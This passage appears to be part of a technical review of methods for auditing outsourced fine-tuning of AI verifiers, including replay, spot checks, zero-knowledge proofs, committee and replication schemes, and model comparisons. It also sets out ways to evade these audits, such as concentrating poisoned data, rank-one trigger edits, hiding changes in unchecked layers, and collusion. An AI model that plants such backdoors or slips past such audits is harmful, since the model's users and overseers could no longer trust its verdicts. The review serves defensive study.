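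The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. Liu and Sharma tried to train a harmful change into a 100-million-parameter model without altering its fingerprint, but the fingerprint detected every version they plotted. They also report near-certain detection of undeclared data in amounts large enough for meaningful poisoning, although they spread that data evenly over the training. A trainer who concentrated it in a few updates would have a much better chance of avoiding detection.

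Recording adds little overhead. Training a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long with recording as without it, and used at most 1.11 times the memory. The replays run on the trainer's own machine, which avoids much of the numerical drift between different machines that *OVIG* has to tolerate.

Running the protected program on the trainer's machine is also the scheme's biggest weakness. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot alter the program, copy its code or imitate its behaviour. They scramble the program so that its secret keys are hard to extract even for someone who can inspect the code. To test this, they gave a copy to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, and asked it to forge a record, which it had not managed after eight hours. That is thin evidence given that the rest of the scheme depends on this program, and they don't claim that it is fully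 secure. Their formal proof assumes a stronger arrangement, such as a virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof of its own work, so it doesn't cover the version of the system that the 1.19 figure applies to.

The scheme also doesn't guarantee anything about the starting weights. If the base model already contains a backdoor, honest fine-tuning will still produce a valid chain that starts from the backdoored weights.

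### How much a spot check can catch

In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), an independent auditor does the replay. The trainer first publishes the exact training plan. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the data), it hashes that epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. Random numbers generated after the commitment then determine which segments the auditor will replay. The trainer can delete the rest. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 compared with keeping every checkpoint.

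The odds of catching a cheat follow from counting. Suppose the training has *N* segments, *b* of them corrupted, and the auditor replays *q* at random. Write C(*n*, *q*) for the number of ways to choose *q* items from *n*. The auditor has C(*N*, *q*) possible selections, and C(*N* − *b*, *q*) of them miss every corrupted segment. The chance of hitting at least one is therefore

P(detect) = 1 − C(*N* − *b*, *q*) / C(*N*, *q*)

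With 1,000 segments and 100 replays, the auditor has a 10% chance of catching a single corrupted segment and about a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten. For a single corrupted segment, the formula reduces to *q*/*N*, the fraction of segments replayed, so a 95% chance of catching it requires replaying 950 segments.

This gives the attacker a reason to concentrate the poison. If the outside trainer scattered its 300 undeclared examples over 1,000 segments, more than 250 segments would contain at least one, and replaying 100 segments would almost certainly catch it. If it put 30 examples in each of ten segments, it would escape detection about a third of the time. A backdoor inserted early might fade during later training, but the trainer could insert it near the end. But fine-tuning a verifier is often short enough that the auditor could replay all of it.

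Nguyen and colleagues' measurements roughly agree with the arithmetic. They trained small image and data models with up to 500,000 parameters, and the auditor replayed ten segments of each run. When the trainer had fabricated 10% of the run, 31% to 49% of these partly fabricated runs passed the spot check, compared with a predicted maximum of about 35%. The auditor rejected every run with secretly altered labels, because the alterations affected every segment. If a trainer tampered with only one segment, the auditor would catch it 1.5% to 12% of the time.

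The formula assumes that a corrupted segment always fails when the auditor replays it. Nguyen and colleagues measure the error as

*e* = ‖*Ŵ* − *W*′‖ / ‖*Ŵ* − *W*‖

where *W* is the segment's starting weights, *W*′ is the end point the trainer committed to, and *Ŵ* is where the auditor's replay ends. If the trainer never ran the segment and just copied the starting weights, *e* is 1. But for one type of image model, honest replays varied so much that the permitted error went as high as 0.84. One partly invented segment passed with an error of 0.58. A few poisoned examples would probably change a segment by much less than that.

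The design also has two loopholes. If the trainer learns after each epoch which segments the auditor has picked, it can cheat freely once all ten have passed. The auditor could fix this by deciding separately for each segment whether to check it. The protocol also doesn't require the segments to join up into one run that ends at the delivered model, so a trainer could commit to an honest run and deliver a different model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also have not yet built the part that publishes the roots.

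Verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model once, mostly because the auditor trains a reference model to screen for unusual statistics. The spot check alone takes under 1.5 seconds and did as well as the full system or slightly better, but the auditor still has to do some training of its own to decide how much error to permit.

An auditor could also use information about the segments to choose which ones to replay. Jia and colleagues suggested replaying the largest weight changes first, but an attacker who knows this will keep the malicious changes small. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for outsourced fine-tuning, seals a log of measurements from every step, groups the steps by those measurements and samples at random. This keeps the audit partly unpredictable while focusing it on suspicious steps.

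### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A spot check can miss corrupted updates because it examines only a sample of the training steps. A zero-knowledge proof of training can cover every step, which makes a single corrupted update as hard to hide as many, and the auditor never sees the data or the weights. The trainer expresses the training as a long list of equations and produces a short proof that they all hold. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), such a proof rules out using an unapproved example, skipping or reordering updates, and changing the training settings, apart from a negligible chance of error.

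The obstacle to using these proofs is the computation they require. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) credits Garg and colleagues with defining them and describes Kaizen as an attempt to make them practical for deeper networks. Kaizen still needs about 15 minutes per training step on VGG-11, an image model that is tiny by current standards.

Fine-tuning is easier to prove. LoRA, a common method, freezes the base model and trains two thin matrices, whose product is added to the original weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved LoRA updates on language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. One update on one example took two to four minutes to prove, plus three to nine minutes to compute the commitments. If those times add up, proving one pass over 5,000 examples would take a single GPU 16 to 46 days. A company buying a verifier for important decisions might still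 pay for that, and more GPUs would presumably shorten the wait.

Some newer methods are faster because they prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a committed model performs on text that the auditor picks after the commitment. The trainer can't tune the model to the test or swap in a different model, but the proof doesn't cover the training steps. For a verifier, this amounts to a tamper-proof accuracy test, which can miss a rare trigger just as the company's test on 2,000 changes could.

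### Proofs that the weights changed only a little

Another approach limits how much fine-tuning could have changed the model, without checking how the training was run. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) describes proofs that the difference Δ = *W*\* − *W*₀ between a fine-tuned model *W*\* and a trusted base model *W*₀ falls within a class that the auditor has approved. The class can limit the overall size of Δ, the number of weights changed, or the rank of Δ, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in the change. LoRA updates have low rank by design.

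| System | What it proves | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | A full training step | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes | Not given |
| zkLoRA | One LoRA update on one example | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes, plus 3 to 9 for commitments | Under 4 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Performance on the auditor's text | 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 seconds for the parts tested | Under half a second |
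| Shang and Chen | The change stays within a class | 7 billion parameters | 8.2 minutes | 0.31 seconds |

Shang and Chen's method takes by far the least computation of any way to prove something about a whole fine-tuning run, because it needs only one proof however many steps there were. In their tests, it almost always exposed an update whose rank exceeded the limit. The size limit seems less reliable, because their derivation replaces one measure of size with a smaller one. This does not preserve the bound, so an honest update could fail the check.

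A small change can still hold a backdoor. The simplest kind of change has rank one and is written Δ = *uv*ᵀ. When an input reaches the changed layer as a vector *x*, the change adds *u*(*v* · *x*) to the layer's output. An attacker can choose *v* to line up with the trigger and to be nearly perpendicular to ordinary inputs. On ordinary inputs *v* · *x* is then close to zero and the output barely changes, but on the trigger *v* · *x* is large, and the added multiple of *u* pushes the verdict towards "accept". Limiting the number of changed weights doesn't rule out a backdoor either, since one of the attacks described earlier changes only the numbers that represent a single word.

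Shang and Chen argue that backdoors usually need larger or more complex changes than honest fine-tuning. This may be true of crude attacks, but a trainer who runs ordinary LoRA on poisoned data gets an update of the permitted rank. Shang and Chen accept that their proofs limit changes to the weights, not to behaviour. The proofs would still be useful against a trainer who secretly replaced the whole model.

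### Who makes the commitment independent

All of these guarantees depend on when the trainer publishes the commitment. If the trainer publishes the root only after training, they may have fabricated the record first. The trainer should publish the roots of the data and starting weights before training, and the roots of the checkpoints during it. The auditor should make its random choices after all these roots are published.

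Someone other than the trainer also has to keep a copy of the root. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a pipeline that hashes each example together with its label, and suggests publishing the root in an append-only log, such as the public logs for website certificates. The training program checks the root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match. For a private contract, sending the root to the buyer may be enough. But if the buyer's customers later want to know whether the verifier was sound, they will want a root that neither company could have replaced.

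The hardware is harder to make independent. An auditor who uses the method of Choi and colleagues needs the trainer's data and weights, as well as machines that can reproduce parts of the original run. According to *ReplayAudit*, a scheme called AFTUNE relies on a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, which means trusting whoever designed the enclave. *Training Witnesses* instead requires trusting whoever wrote the signing program. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid trusted hardware but require more computing time from the trainer.

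Even an independent commitment covers only the training and the finished file. It doesn't show that the company's server used that file for a particular verdict. Showing that requires a separate commitment to the verdicts.

### When the declared data is poisoned

The main limit of replay, that a perfect record of training on poisoned data passes, also applies to signed chains and zero-knowledge proofs.

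How much this matters depends on who supplied the data. In the earlier example, the company labelled the past changes itself, so it can publish the root of its data set and require the trainer to use that data. If the trainer adds 300 examples openly, the root will no longer match, and if it adds them secretly, it risks failing a replay. But if a disgruntled engineer at the company mislabelled 300 changes before the root was computed, the commitment binds the trainer to those wrong labels too.

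Zero-knowledge proofs can make this worse by hiding the data from people who might notice the problem. ZkAudit, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes, partly addresses this. The trainer proves that the committed data produced the committed model, and auditors can later request the result of a calculation they choose. For instance, an auditor might count the "accept" labels on changes that contain a certain comment, but would first have to suspect the comment.

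Even when the training data is open, reading it may not reveal a problem. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the same base model on the lists. The second model also came to prefer owls. The experiment described earlier, in which a model learned from number lists to answer Michael in German, shows that such data can also carry behaviour that depends on a trigger.

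Neither experiment used a verifier, and the effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models. This gives the company little protection, because it chose a freely available base model. A trainer could fine-tune a copy of that model to favour certain code, use it to generate thousands of harmless-looking reviews, and declare them all as training data. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with any single example, and an auditor who replayed the whole run would get the same corrupted verifier.

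The record becomes more useful once someone discovers the corruption by other means. If the company learns which batch of reviews caused the corruption, it can look up who supplied the batch and search its other verifiers' records for the same text. It might then be able to retrain from the last checkpoint before the batch was used, instead of from the base model.

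## Experiments that repeat training steps with independent trainers or a committee

To check a training record, an auditor repeats some of the training and compares the results with the trainer's. Honest training on two types of chip usually produces slightly different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the trainer cheated. Some researchers solve this by making every machine produce exactly the same numbers. Others measure how far honest runs drift apart and reject only larger differences. None of these experiments involved training a judge, guardrail or reward model, so applying the results to verifiers is an inference, though a safer one for verifiers that choose from fixed labels than for those that write text.

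### Why honest runs drift apart

A computer stores most numbers approximately, so it has to round the result of nearly every calculation. In a common 16-bit format, for example, the largest number is 65,504 and the next one down is 65,472. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show how this makes the order of addition matter:

(65504 − 65504) + 1 = 1

65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the computer has to store −65,503, which the format doesn't contain. It rounds this to −65,504, and the 1 disappears.

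GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, add up thousands of numbers in parallel, and different types of GPU add them in different orders, so their results can differ. Badash and colleagues give a short calculation whose exact answer is 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 returns 0.0020 and its L40S returns 0. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other reasons that results differ between chips. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, which NVIDIA's don't do by default. The same random seed can also produce different random numbers on different chips.

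These differences grow during training because each step starts from the previous step's weights. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same image model on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software and random seed. The finished models' accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%. That gap is harmless in itself, but it means the hashes of the honest results don't match, and it gives a dishonest trainer an excuse for small discrepancies.

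### Making the replay match exactly

The easiest way to get an exact match is to use the same equipment. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results whenever they repeated a run on the same type of GPU. The company in the earlier example could therefore specify the GPU and software in its contract, and hire an auditor who has both.

Their own method lets the trainer and the auditor use different GPUs. Both do each calculation at a higher precision than the final model needs and then round the result, which removes most of the differences. A difference remains when the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, as when 2.4999 rounds to 2 and 2.5001 rounds to 3. The trainer logs which way it rounded the values near a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per training step. With those corrections, the weights were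 identical for every pairing of the three GPU types.

Exact matches make disputes easy to settle. The trainer and the auditor each build a Merkle tree of their checkpoints. If the roots differ, they work down the trees to find the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then has to repeat only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one.

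The method slowed training by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and auditing by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. The rounding log used about 20 megabytes per step even for a small GPT-2 model. According to *OVIG*, the method needs over 1,100 times as much storage as OVIG does. A dishonest trainer could also falsify the log to influence the auditor's rounding. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would let the trainer choose only among models that differ in a few rounding decisions, and that this isn't enough to insert a particular backdoor. They leave a full analysis to future work.

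Newer systems avoid the log by fixing the order of the calculations. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a software library that makes different GPUs carry out common operations in the same order. Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. They also fixed the rounding rules, the random numbers and the order of the data. Anyone can now repeat any single step on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get the same result down to the last bit. Repeating the whole run on one such machine isn't feasible, so Donaghy and colleagues invite many auditors to certify individual steps. But the trainer has to adopt the software from the start, and the fixed order slows the calculations.

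Badash and colleagues' method requires extra work from the auditor but no changes to the trainer's software. They ran tests to find out how NVIDIA GPUs order and round their sums, then imitated this on a CPU. The imitation matched the GPU exactly in all their tests, which covered three generations of GPU. The auditor needs to know only which GPU the trainer used. However, the method covers only matrix multiplication, which is most but not all of the computation in training. CPUs are also much slower than GPUs at matrix multiplication, so the method probably suits short spot checks best.

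Exact replay already works on models large enough to serve as judges. *ReplayAudit* reports reproducing 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The same experiments show that spot checks can take longer than the number of chosen steps suggests, because the auditor has to start from the nearest earlier checkpoint and repeat every step up to the chosen one. The researchers also measured whether focusing on suspicious steps saves time. They used known attacks to work out how many steps an auditor would have to check for a 90% chance of picking a corrupted one, then timed audits of that size on an honest run. With the numbers of checks needed for two learning-rate attacks, the focused audit took 49% and 67% less time than one that chose steps at random. With the number needed for skipped updates, which had not looked unusual, it took 38% more time.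 The savings are optimistic because a real auditor wouldn't know the attack in advance.

Requiring an exact match leaves no tolerance for an attacker to exploit. If the outside trainer slipped even one undeclared example into a batch, a replay of that step would almost certainly end at different weights. For a short fine-tuning run on agreed hardware, exact matching looks like the best form of replay. The alternative is to set a limit on how much the weights may differ. If the limit is too strict, honest trainers fail, and if it is too loose, a small attack can pass as drift.

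### Comparing several providers' versions of the same training

Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, avoid setting the limit in advance. Their client sends the same stretch of training to several cloud providers and treats the results that agree most closely as honest. The method is called RTTD, short for Replicate Training To Detect, and it works as follows:

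1. The main provider trains the whole model in segments and returns a checkpoint after each one.
2. For some randomly chosen segments, the client also sends the starting weights, data and settings to the other providers.
3. The client measures the distance between every pair of returned models.
4. The client sorts the distances and finds the most tightly clustered group.
5. The client tests whether the main provider's distances fit that group.

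If 8 of 16 providers are honest, 28 of the 120 pairs of models consist of two honest models. The distances in those 28 pairs should be small and similar, because the honest providers all did the same work. A provider that plants a backdoor teaches its model a second task, which moves it away from the honest models and from those of other cheats. The client therefore searches the sorted list of distances for the 28 neighbouring values with the least variance. If the main provider is honest, seven of its distances should fit this group. The client checks this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which estimates how often two sets of numbers from the same source would differ this much by chance. If that probability is below 1%, the client rejects the segment. The client needs a minimum estimate of the number of honest providers to know how large a group to look for.

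The client can measure the distance between two models by comparing their weights directly. This takes little compute, but an attacker can use a low learning rate to keep the backdoored weights close to honest ones. Jia and colleagues prefer Zest, which compares the models' behaviour. The client takes some ordinary inputs, hides random parts of each one and records how the model being tested labels the results. A linear model then estimates how much each part contributes to each label. These estimates form the tested model's signature, and the Zest distance is the cosine distance between two signatures.

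The main tests used image classifiers, with eight honest servers and eight malicious ones that each used a different attack or trigger. Over 15 runs, RTTD flagged all 120 malicious servers and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones. It also withstood attackers who knew how it worked and trained their backdoored models to imitate a clean model's Zest signature, even when they knew exactly which inputs the client would use.

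In the only text experiment, three honest servers and two malicious ones fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to sort news articles by topic. One malicious server used special words as a trigger and the other used a sentence structure. RTTD correctly classified all five servers as honest or malicious. This experiment is the most similar to training a verifier, but five servers are too few to estimate an error rate.

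RTTD was much less accurate (74%) at the very start of training, when the weights were still random and honest results varied widely. Jia and colleagues consider this a minor weakness because later training tends to erase early backdoors. Fine-tuning a verifier mostly avoids the problem of random weights because it starts from a trained model, but it is also short, so an early backdoor has less time to fade.

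A more serious weakness may be the assumption that every backdoor changes a model's overall behaviour. All the attacks in these tests trained the backdoor into the model. A direct edit to the weights, like the rank-one change described earlier, might leave the model's outputs almost unchanged except on inputs with the trigger. The Zest inputs don't contain the trigger, so the signature might barely change.

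#### Honest servers and collusion

RTTD needed about six honest servers to reach 95% accuracy, whether there were eight servers or 22. So the honest servers can be in the minority, as long as there are enough of them to form a recognisable group. With five servers, the statistical test had too few distances to work with, so Jia and colleagues replaced it with a simpler outlier rule. This rule made no mistakes, but they chose its cut-off to suit their own results and don't claim that it would work elsewhere.

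A minority of honest servers is enough only if the dishonest ones don't collude. If several dishonest servers return the same backdoored model, the distances between their models are zero, so they form a tighter group than the honest servers do. In the example with 16 providers, eight colluding providers would produce 28 distances of zero, and the client would probably take those eight for the honest group and accuse the other eight.

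Jia and colleagues tested a milder case, in which a client with only three providers sent each of them the same task five times. The one malicious provider returned the same backdoored model every time. RTTD still caught the backdoor because 10 of the 15 models were honest. Jia and colleagues expect many errors once colluding models equal or outnumber honest ones.

Providers could also end up with the same backdoor without colluding. If they all used the same compromised training library, their models might agree closely and all be corrupted. A client would be safer choosing providers that use different software as well as having different owners.

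#### What replication costs

As with other spot checks, the chance of catching a one-step attack equals the share of the training that the client repeats. The extra cost also depends on the number of servers. If the client repeats *m* segments of *k* steps on *n* servers, including the main one, then

added training steps = *mk*(*n* − 1)

One of the training runs had 45 segments. Repeating nine of them on 16 servers would catch a one-step attack 20% of the time and add three times as much training as the original run. Raising the chance to 95% would require repeating 43 segments, which would add more than 14 times the original training. Using eight servers, six of them honest, would keep the 20% chance while adding 1.4 times the original training. An attack that spans more segments is easier to catch. If ten segments were corrupted, nine checks would include at least one of them about 92%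 of the time, according to the counting formula for spot checks.

#### Which verifiers it suits

Zest works only on models that choose from a fixed set of labels. An accept/reject verifier does this, so the company could hide parts of a code change and record how the verdicts shift. The same method would work for a safety filter. A judge that scores answers from 1 to 5 and writes feedback is harder to test. The client could treat the five scores as labels, but would miss a backdoor that affected only the written feedback. Jia and colleagues know of no suitable distance for models that generate text.

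### Repeating single steps on the last layers

RTTD needs many trainers because it compares whole segments, in which honest results can vary. A single step on identical hardware produces almost no variation, so one auditor may be enough. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) uses this low variation in a method called Proof-of-Training-Steps (PoTS). The method is intended for a team supervisor who checks a developer's work during training and can therefore detect an attack at the step where it starts.

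The trainer runs one step and gives the auditor the new weights, the batch of data and the settings. The auditor starts from the same old weights and repeats the step, but updates only the last part of the model. This always includes the language modelling head, the final layer that turns the model's internal activity into a prediction of the next token. The auditor accepts the step if

‖*W*ᵃ − *W*ᵗ‖ < ε

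where *W*ᵃ and *W*ᵗ are the auditor's and the trainer's versions of the last layers, and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary Euclidean distance. The auditor sets the limit ε by repeating honest training and measuring how much the results vary.

The shortcut works for one step because every layer's update depends on the old weights, which both sides share. After that, the auditor's frozen layers are out of date, and the errors build up. When Seddik and colleagues repeated up to four steps in a row without refreshing those layers, the check became less reliable.

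The experiments used four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on poisoned batches that taught them either to refuse ordinary requests or to obey harmful ones when a trigger was present. Checking a step took as little as a third of the time needed to train it, so an auditor who checked every step would still add at least a third to the computing time.

When the auditor compared only the final layer, poisoning 10% of a batch visibly increased the distance for three of the four models. For the fourth, Llama 3.2-1B, the increase appeared only when half the batch was poisoned. This gap was serious because poisoning 10% of a batch already made that model refuse 56.4% of requests with the trigger, and poisoning 25% made it refuse 88.1%. Comparing a few more layers helped. The method also detected trainers who secretly ran one to three extra poisoned steps before reporting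 their weights.

Seddik and colleagues report how far the poisoned weights moved compared with honest ones, but not how often a fixed limit would catch an attack or reject an honest step. This makes it hard to compare PoTS with RTTD on accuracy.

The check also seems easy to evade. A trainer who knows that the auditor compares only the last layers could update those honestly and put the backdoor in the earlier ones. The auditor would start the next step from the altered weights, so the last layers would match again. The experiments did not test this, because their poisoned batches changed the whole model. The auditor could choose which layers to compare after the trainer has committed to the weights, but checking an early layer means calculating back through all the later ones, which would lose much of the saving in computation.

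PoTS also fits many verifiers poorly. LoRA usually leaves the final layer unchanged, so checking that layer would give no information about a LoRA update. Reward models and accept/reject verifiers often have a small scoring layer in place of the language modelling head, and nobody has shown that this layer is equally sensitive to poisoning. PoTS best fits a judge that writes text and whose weights were all fine-tuned on the same hardware that the auditor uses.

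### A committee with a calibrated tolerance

*OVIG* (Optimistic Verification of AI Training Integrity via Gradient Signals) allows different hardware and repeats much longer stretches of training, up to thousands of steps at a time. It is "optimistic" because the client accepts the result by default and checks only random parts of it.

The client commits to the data and starting weights before training, and the trainer later commits to weights saved at regular intervals. A random draw then picks the intervals to check. Each committee member replays those intervals from the saved starting point, and the majority decides.

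The committee compares gradients instead of weights. At the end of an interval, each member has two versions of the weights, its own and the trainer's. The member calculates the gradient for both on the same batch of data. If the weights differ by a small amount δ, the gradients differ by roughly

∇*L*(*W* + δ) − ∇*L*(*W*) ≈ *H*δ

where *L* is the loss and *H* describes how sharply it curves in each direction. A change that strongly affects what the model is learning therefore stands out more than a change of the same size that hardly matters.

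To find out how much difference is normal, someone first runs honest training on several types of GPU. The experiments used ten, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. A gradient has a separate value for each weight, so the calibration produces a whole distribution of differences. The committee compares this distribution with the new one at 23 percentiles, from the smallest differences to the largest:

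*Q*ₚ(|*g*′ − *g*\*|) ≤ 3*B*(*p*) for every percentile *p*

Here *g*′ and *g*\* are the gradients at the committee's weights and the trainer's weights, *Q*ₚ is the *p*th percentile of the differences between them, and *B*(*p*) is the same percentile in the honest runs. The factor of 3 is a safety margin. A second check does the same with relative differences. A large change to a few weights should still show up in the highest percentiles, even though a single overall distance could hide it.

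#### Assumptions

The scheme depends on a long list of conditions:

- Nobody can change a commitment after it is published.
- The trainer can't predict which intervals the committee will check.
- Most committee members are honest and actually do the replays.
- Whoever measures the normal drift does so honestly, before training starts.
- The trainer keeps the evidence and lets the committee see it, including the data.
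- The trainer acts out of financial self-interest.
- Nobody attacks the optimizer state directly.

The last condition matters for fine-tuning because common optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients. An attacker who tampers with these averages could steer later updates without touching the current weights. The committee checks that the saved optimizer state is consistent with its replay, but *OVIG* excludes attacks on that state from its claims. The overhead measurements used a simpler optimizer that keeps no such averages.

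#### Attacks and false rejections

The experiments covered two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. In the first set of tests, the trainer dropped a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, calculated at lower precision or altered the inputs. The committee's check caught every attacked interval and rejected no honest ones. Changing even one token per input typically produced gradient differences about 700 times the permitted limit when the committee checked single steps of Qwen3-4B, the larger language model.

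The second set of tests used a trainer who knew the limit and stayed just inside it. The trainer added a small change to each gradient to try to flip the model's prediction on a chosen example. Without any check, this attack flipped 86% of the chosen predictions for Qwen3-4B and all of them for the two classifiers. Within the limit, it flipped none, even though the researchers had picked the examples that were easiest to flip. The same attack defeated the researchers' versions of each earlier method in at least one setting.

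These results are strong, but the 0% attack success rate applies only to intervals that the committee opened. The second attack changed individual predictions and did not install a trigger, and a change that affects only inputs with a trigger might have little effect on the gradient for a clean batch. *OVIG* promises to catch only deviations that show up in the gradients, and it is unclear whether an attacker could build a working backdoor that stays below such a low limit.

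False rejections were rare for individual intervals. When the calibration matched the training, the rate was at most 0.433%, even without the safety margin. With the margin, the highest rate was 1.1%, when the researchers calibrated on mathematics problems and then checked training on general instructions. Calibrating on general instructions and then checking training on mathematics problems gave no false rejections.

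Even a small error rate can cause an honest trainer to fail an audit, because one rejected interval is enough to fail the trainer. If a committee checked 25 intervals and each had an independent 1.1% chance of a false rejection, an honest trainer would fail about 24% of the time. At the average rate in these tests, 0.055%, the trainer would fail about 1.4% of the time. A company using this method on a verifier should therefore calibrate the method on data like its own.

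#### Cost and deterrence

A five-member committee that checks 5% of a million-step run in intervals of 2,000 steps reportedly adds 14.3% to the computation needed for training without checks. The run trained only 24.9 million of the parameters in Qwen3-4B, and the figure excludes the initial calibration. It may also be too low. If five members each replay 5% of the steps, their replays add up to a quarter of the training, so a buyer might plan for at least 25% more computation. The long intervals cut the trainer's storage from 90.6 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes.

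With 25 of 500 intervals checked, a trainer who corrupts only one interval escapes 95% of the time. *OVIG* relies on a deposit to make up for this. The trainer loses the deposit and the payment if the committee rejects an interval. Cheating doesn't pay if

(*p* − *f*)(*R* + *D*) > *S* + (1 − *p*)*V*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *f* is the chance of a false rejection, *R* is the payment, *D* is the deposit, *S* is what the trainer saves on computing by cheating, and *V* is the value of a successful attack.

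This works well against a trainer who skips work to save money, with a deposit of only about $493 in the paper's example, but less well against someone who wants to insert a backdoor. With a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of false rejection, the payment and deposit together have to be about 21 times the value of the attack. If getting harmful code past the company's verifier were worth $100,000 to an attacker, the total would have to be about $2.1 million. The company could instead check every interval, which takes much less computation for a short fine-tuning run than for a million steps.

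### How many auditors have to be honest

Exact replay needs the least trust. In the scheme by Srivastava and colleagues, one honest auditor is enough, even if all the others are dishonest, because that auditor can identify the exact disputed step and a judge can repeat it. The scheme still assumes an honest judge and at least one honest auditor willing to do the work.

An *OVIG* committee decides by vote, so a dishonest majority can overrule honest members. If each of five members had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, a corrupt majority would occur about 0.9% of the time. But corruption is unlikely to be independent, since an attacker needs only to bribe three members or compromise software that three of them share. A corrupt majority could also reject honest work and cost the trainer its deposit. Members who vote "accept" without doing the replay also help a dishonest trainer,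 even if they never agreed to.

For RTTD, collusion matters more than the number of dishonest servers. Six honest servers can expose 16 dishonest ones that work separately, but might fail against six that work together. A client should therefore consider who chooses the participants. If the outside trainer recommends the other providers or the committee members, neither method gives the client much protection.

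| Scheme | Who repeats the training | What they compare | What the client must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTTD, by Jia and colleagues | Several other providers | Behaviour of the models after a segment | About six honest providers, and no collusion among the rest | Three times the original training to repeat 9 of 45 segments on 16 servers |
| PoTS, by Seddik and colleagues | One auditor | Weights of the last layers after one step | The auditor, identical hardware, and a trainer who doesn't hide the attack in earlier layers | At least a third of a training step for each step checked |
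| *OVIG* | A committee, five members in the cost test | Gradients at the end of an interval | An honest majority, honest calibration, and a trainer whom the deposit deters | 14.3% more computation to check 5% of the intervals, plus calibration |

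## Tests of finished models: reference comparisons and blind audits

Replaying the training requires the trainer's records, which a trainer with something to hide may refuse to share. The company in the earlier example might receive only the finished verifier. It can still compare the verifier with models it trusts, or hire auditors to look for hidden behaviour. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on image classifiers and chatbots, so any conclusions about judges, guardrails and reward models are inferences. The exception is a US government programme that also tested malware detectors, which count as simple verifiers because they label files as safe or harmful.

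### Ordering a model as a secret customer

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a consumer protection authority pose as an ordinary customer. The authority sends a training provider a data set and exact instructions, then tests the returned model. It knows what an honest result should look like because it has already trained its own models on the same data. RTTD also measures distances between models, but its comparison models come from other providers, who might collude.

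The target is a semantic backdoor, where the trigger is a natural kind of input that has nothing to do with the model's job. For example, a model that sorts pictures of animals and vehicles might have learned to label any picture of fruit "horse". Such a backdoor has no odd patch or word for a search to find. The test works as follows:

1. The authority trains 14 clean models that differ only in their random seeds, and 14 poisoned models with randomly chosen semantic backdoors.
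2. It shows the same images to all the models and measures how differently each pair responds.
3. It gives each model a score, which is the median of its distances from the clean models.
4. It chooses the threshold that best separates its own clean and poisoned models.
5. It rejects the provider's model if the score is above the threshold.

To choose the threshold, the authority maximises

*J* = (share of poisoned models caught) + (share of clean models passed) − 1

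so that *J* is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

Berta and colleagues tried five ways to compare two models' responses to an image. The simplest checked whether the models chose the same label. The most reliable used the raw scores that a model gives to every category before it converts them to probabilities. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the two models' lists of scores for an image, the distance is

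*d* = 1 − (*z*₁ · *z*₂) / (‖*z*₁‖ ‖*z*₂‖)

which is 0 when the two lists are in proportion. The best way to combine the distances was to take their standard deviation over all the images. This is large when two models agree on most images and differ sharply on a few.

The results also depended on the choice of images and the type of training that the authority requested. In adversarial training, the model learns from images with small changes designed to fool it. The table shows how many of the 28 models the test classified correctly with each of two collections of photographs, when the authority judged each model using the other 27.

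| Images used for the comparison | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, ordinary training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 26 | 28 | 26 | 28 |
| Test images altered to fool the model | 26 | 28 | 24 | 28 |
| Images generated from the suspect model | 26 | 26 | 25 | 26 |
| Training images | 25 | 26 | 24 | 23 |
| Random noise | 25 | 23 | 21 | 18 |

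On the same models, K-Arm, an established detector that searches for small trigger patterns, never got more than 19 right.

Requesting adversarial training raised the result to 28 out of 28 models with two of the five kinds of image. Berta and colleagues don't explain why, but adversarially trained models may rely less on accidental details that vary between honest runs, which would make the clean models more alike. The evidence for the benefit is fairly thin, since the gain was only two to four models and stronger adversarial training brought the Imagenette result back down to 26. Even a perfect score on 28 models is consistent with a true accuracy of about 90%.

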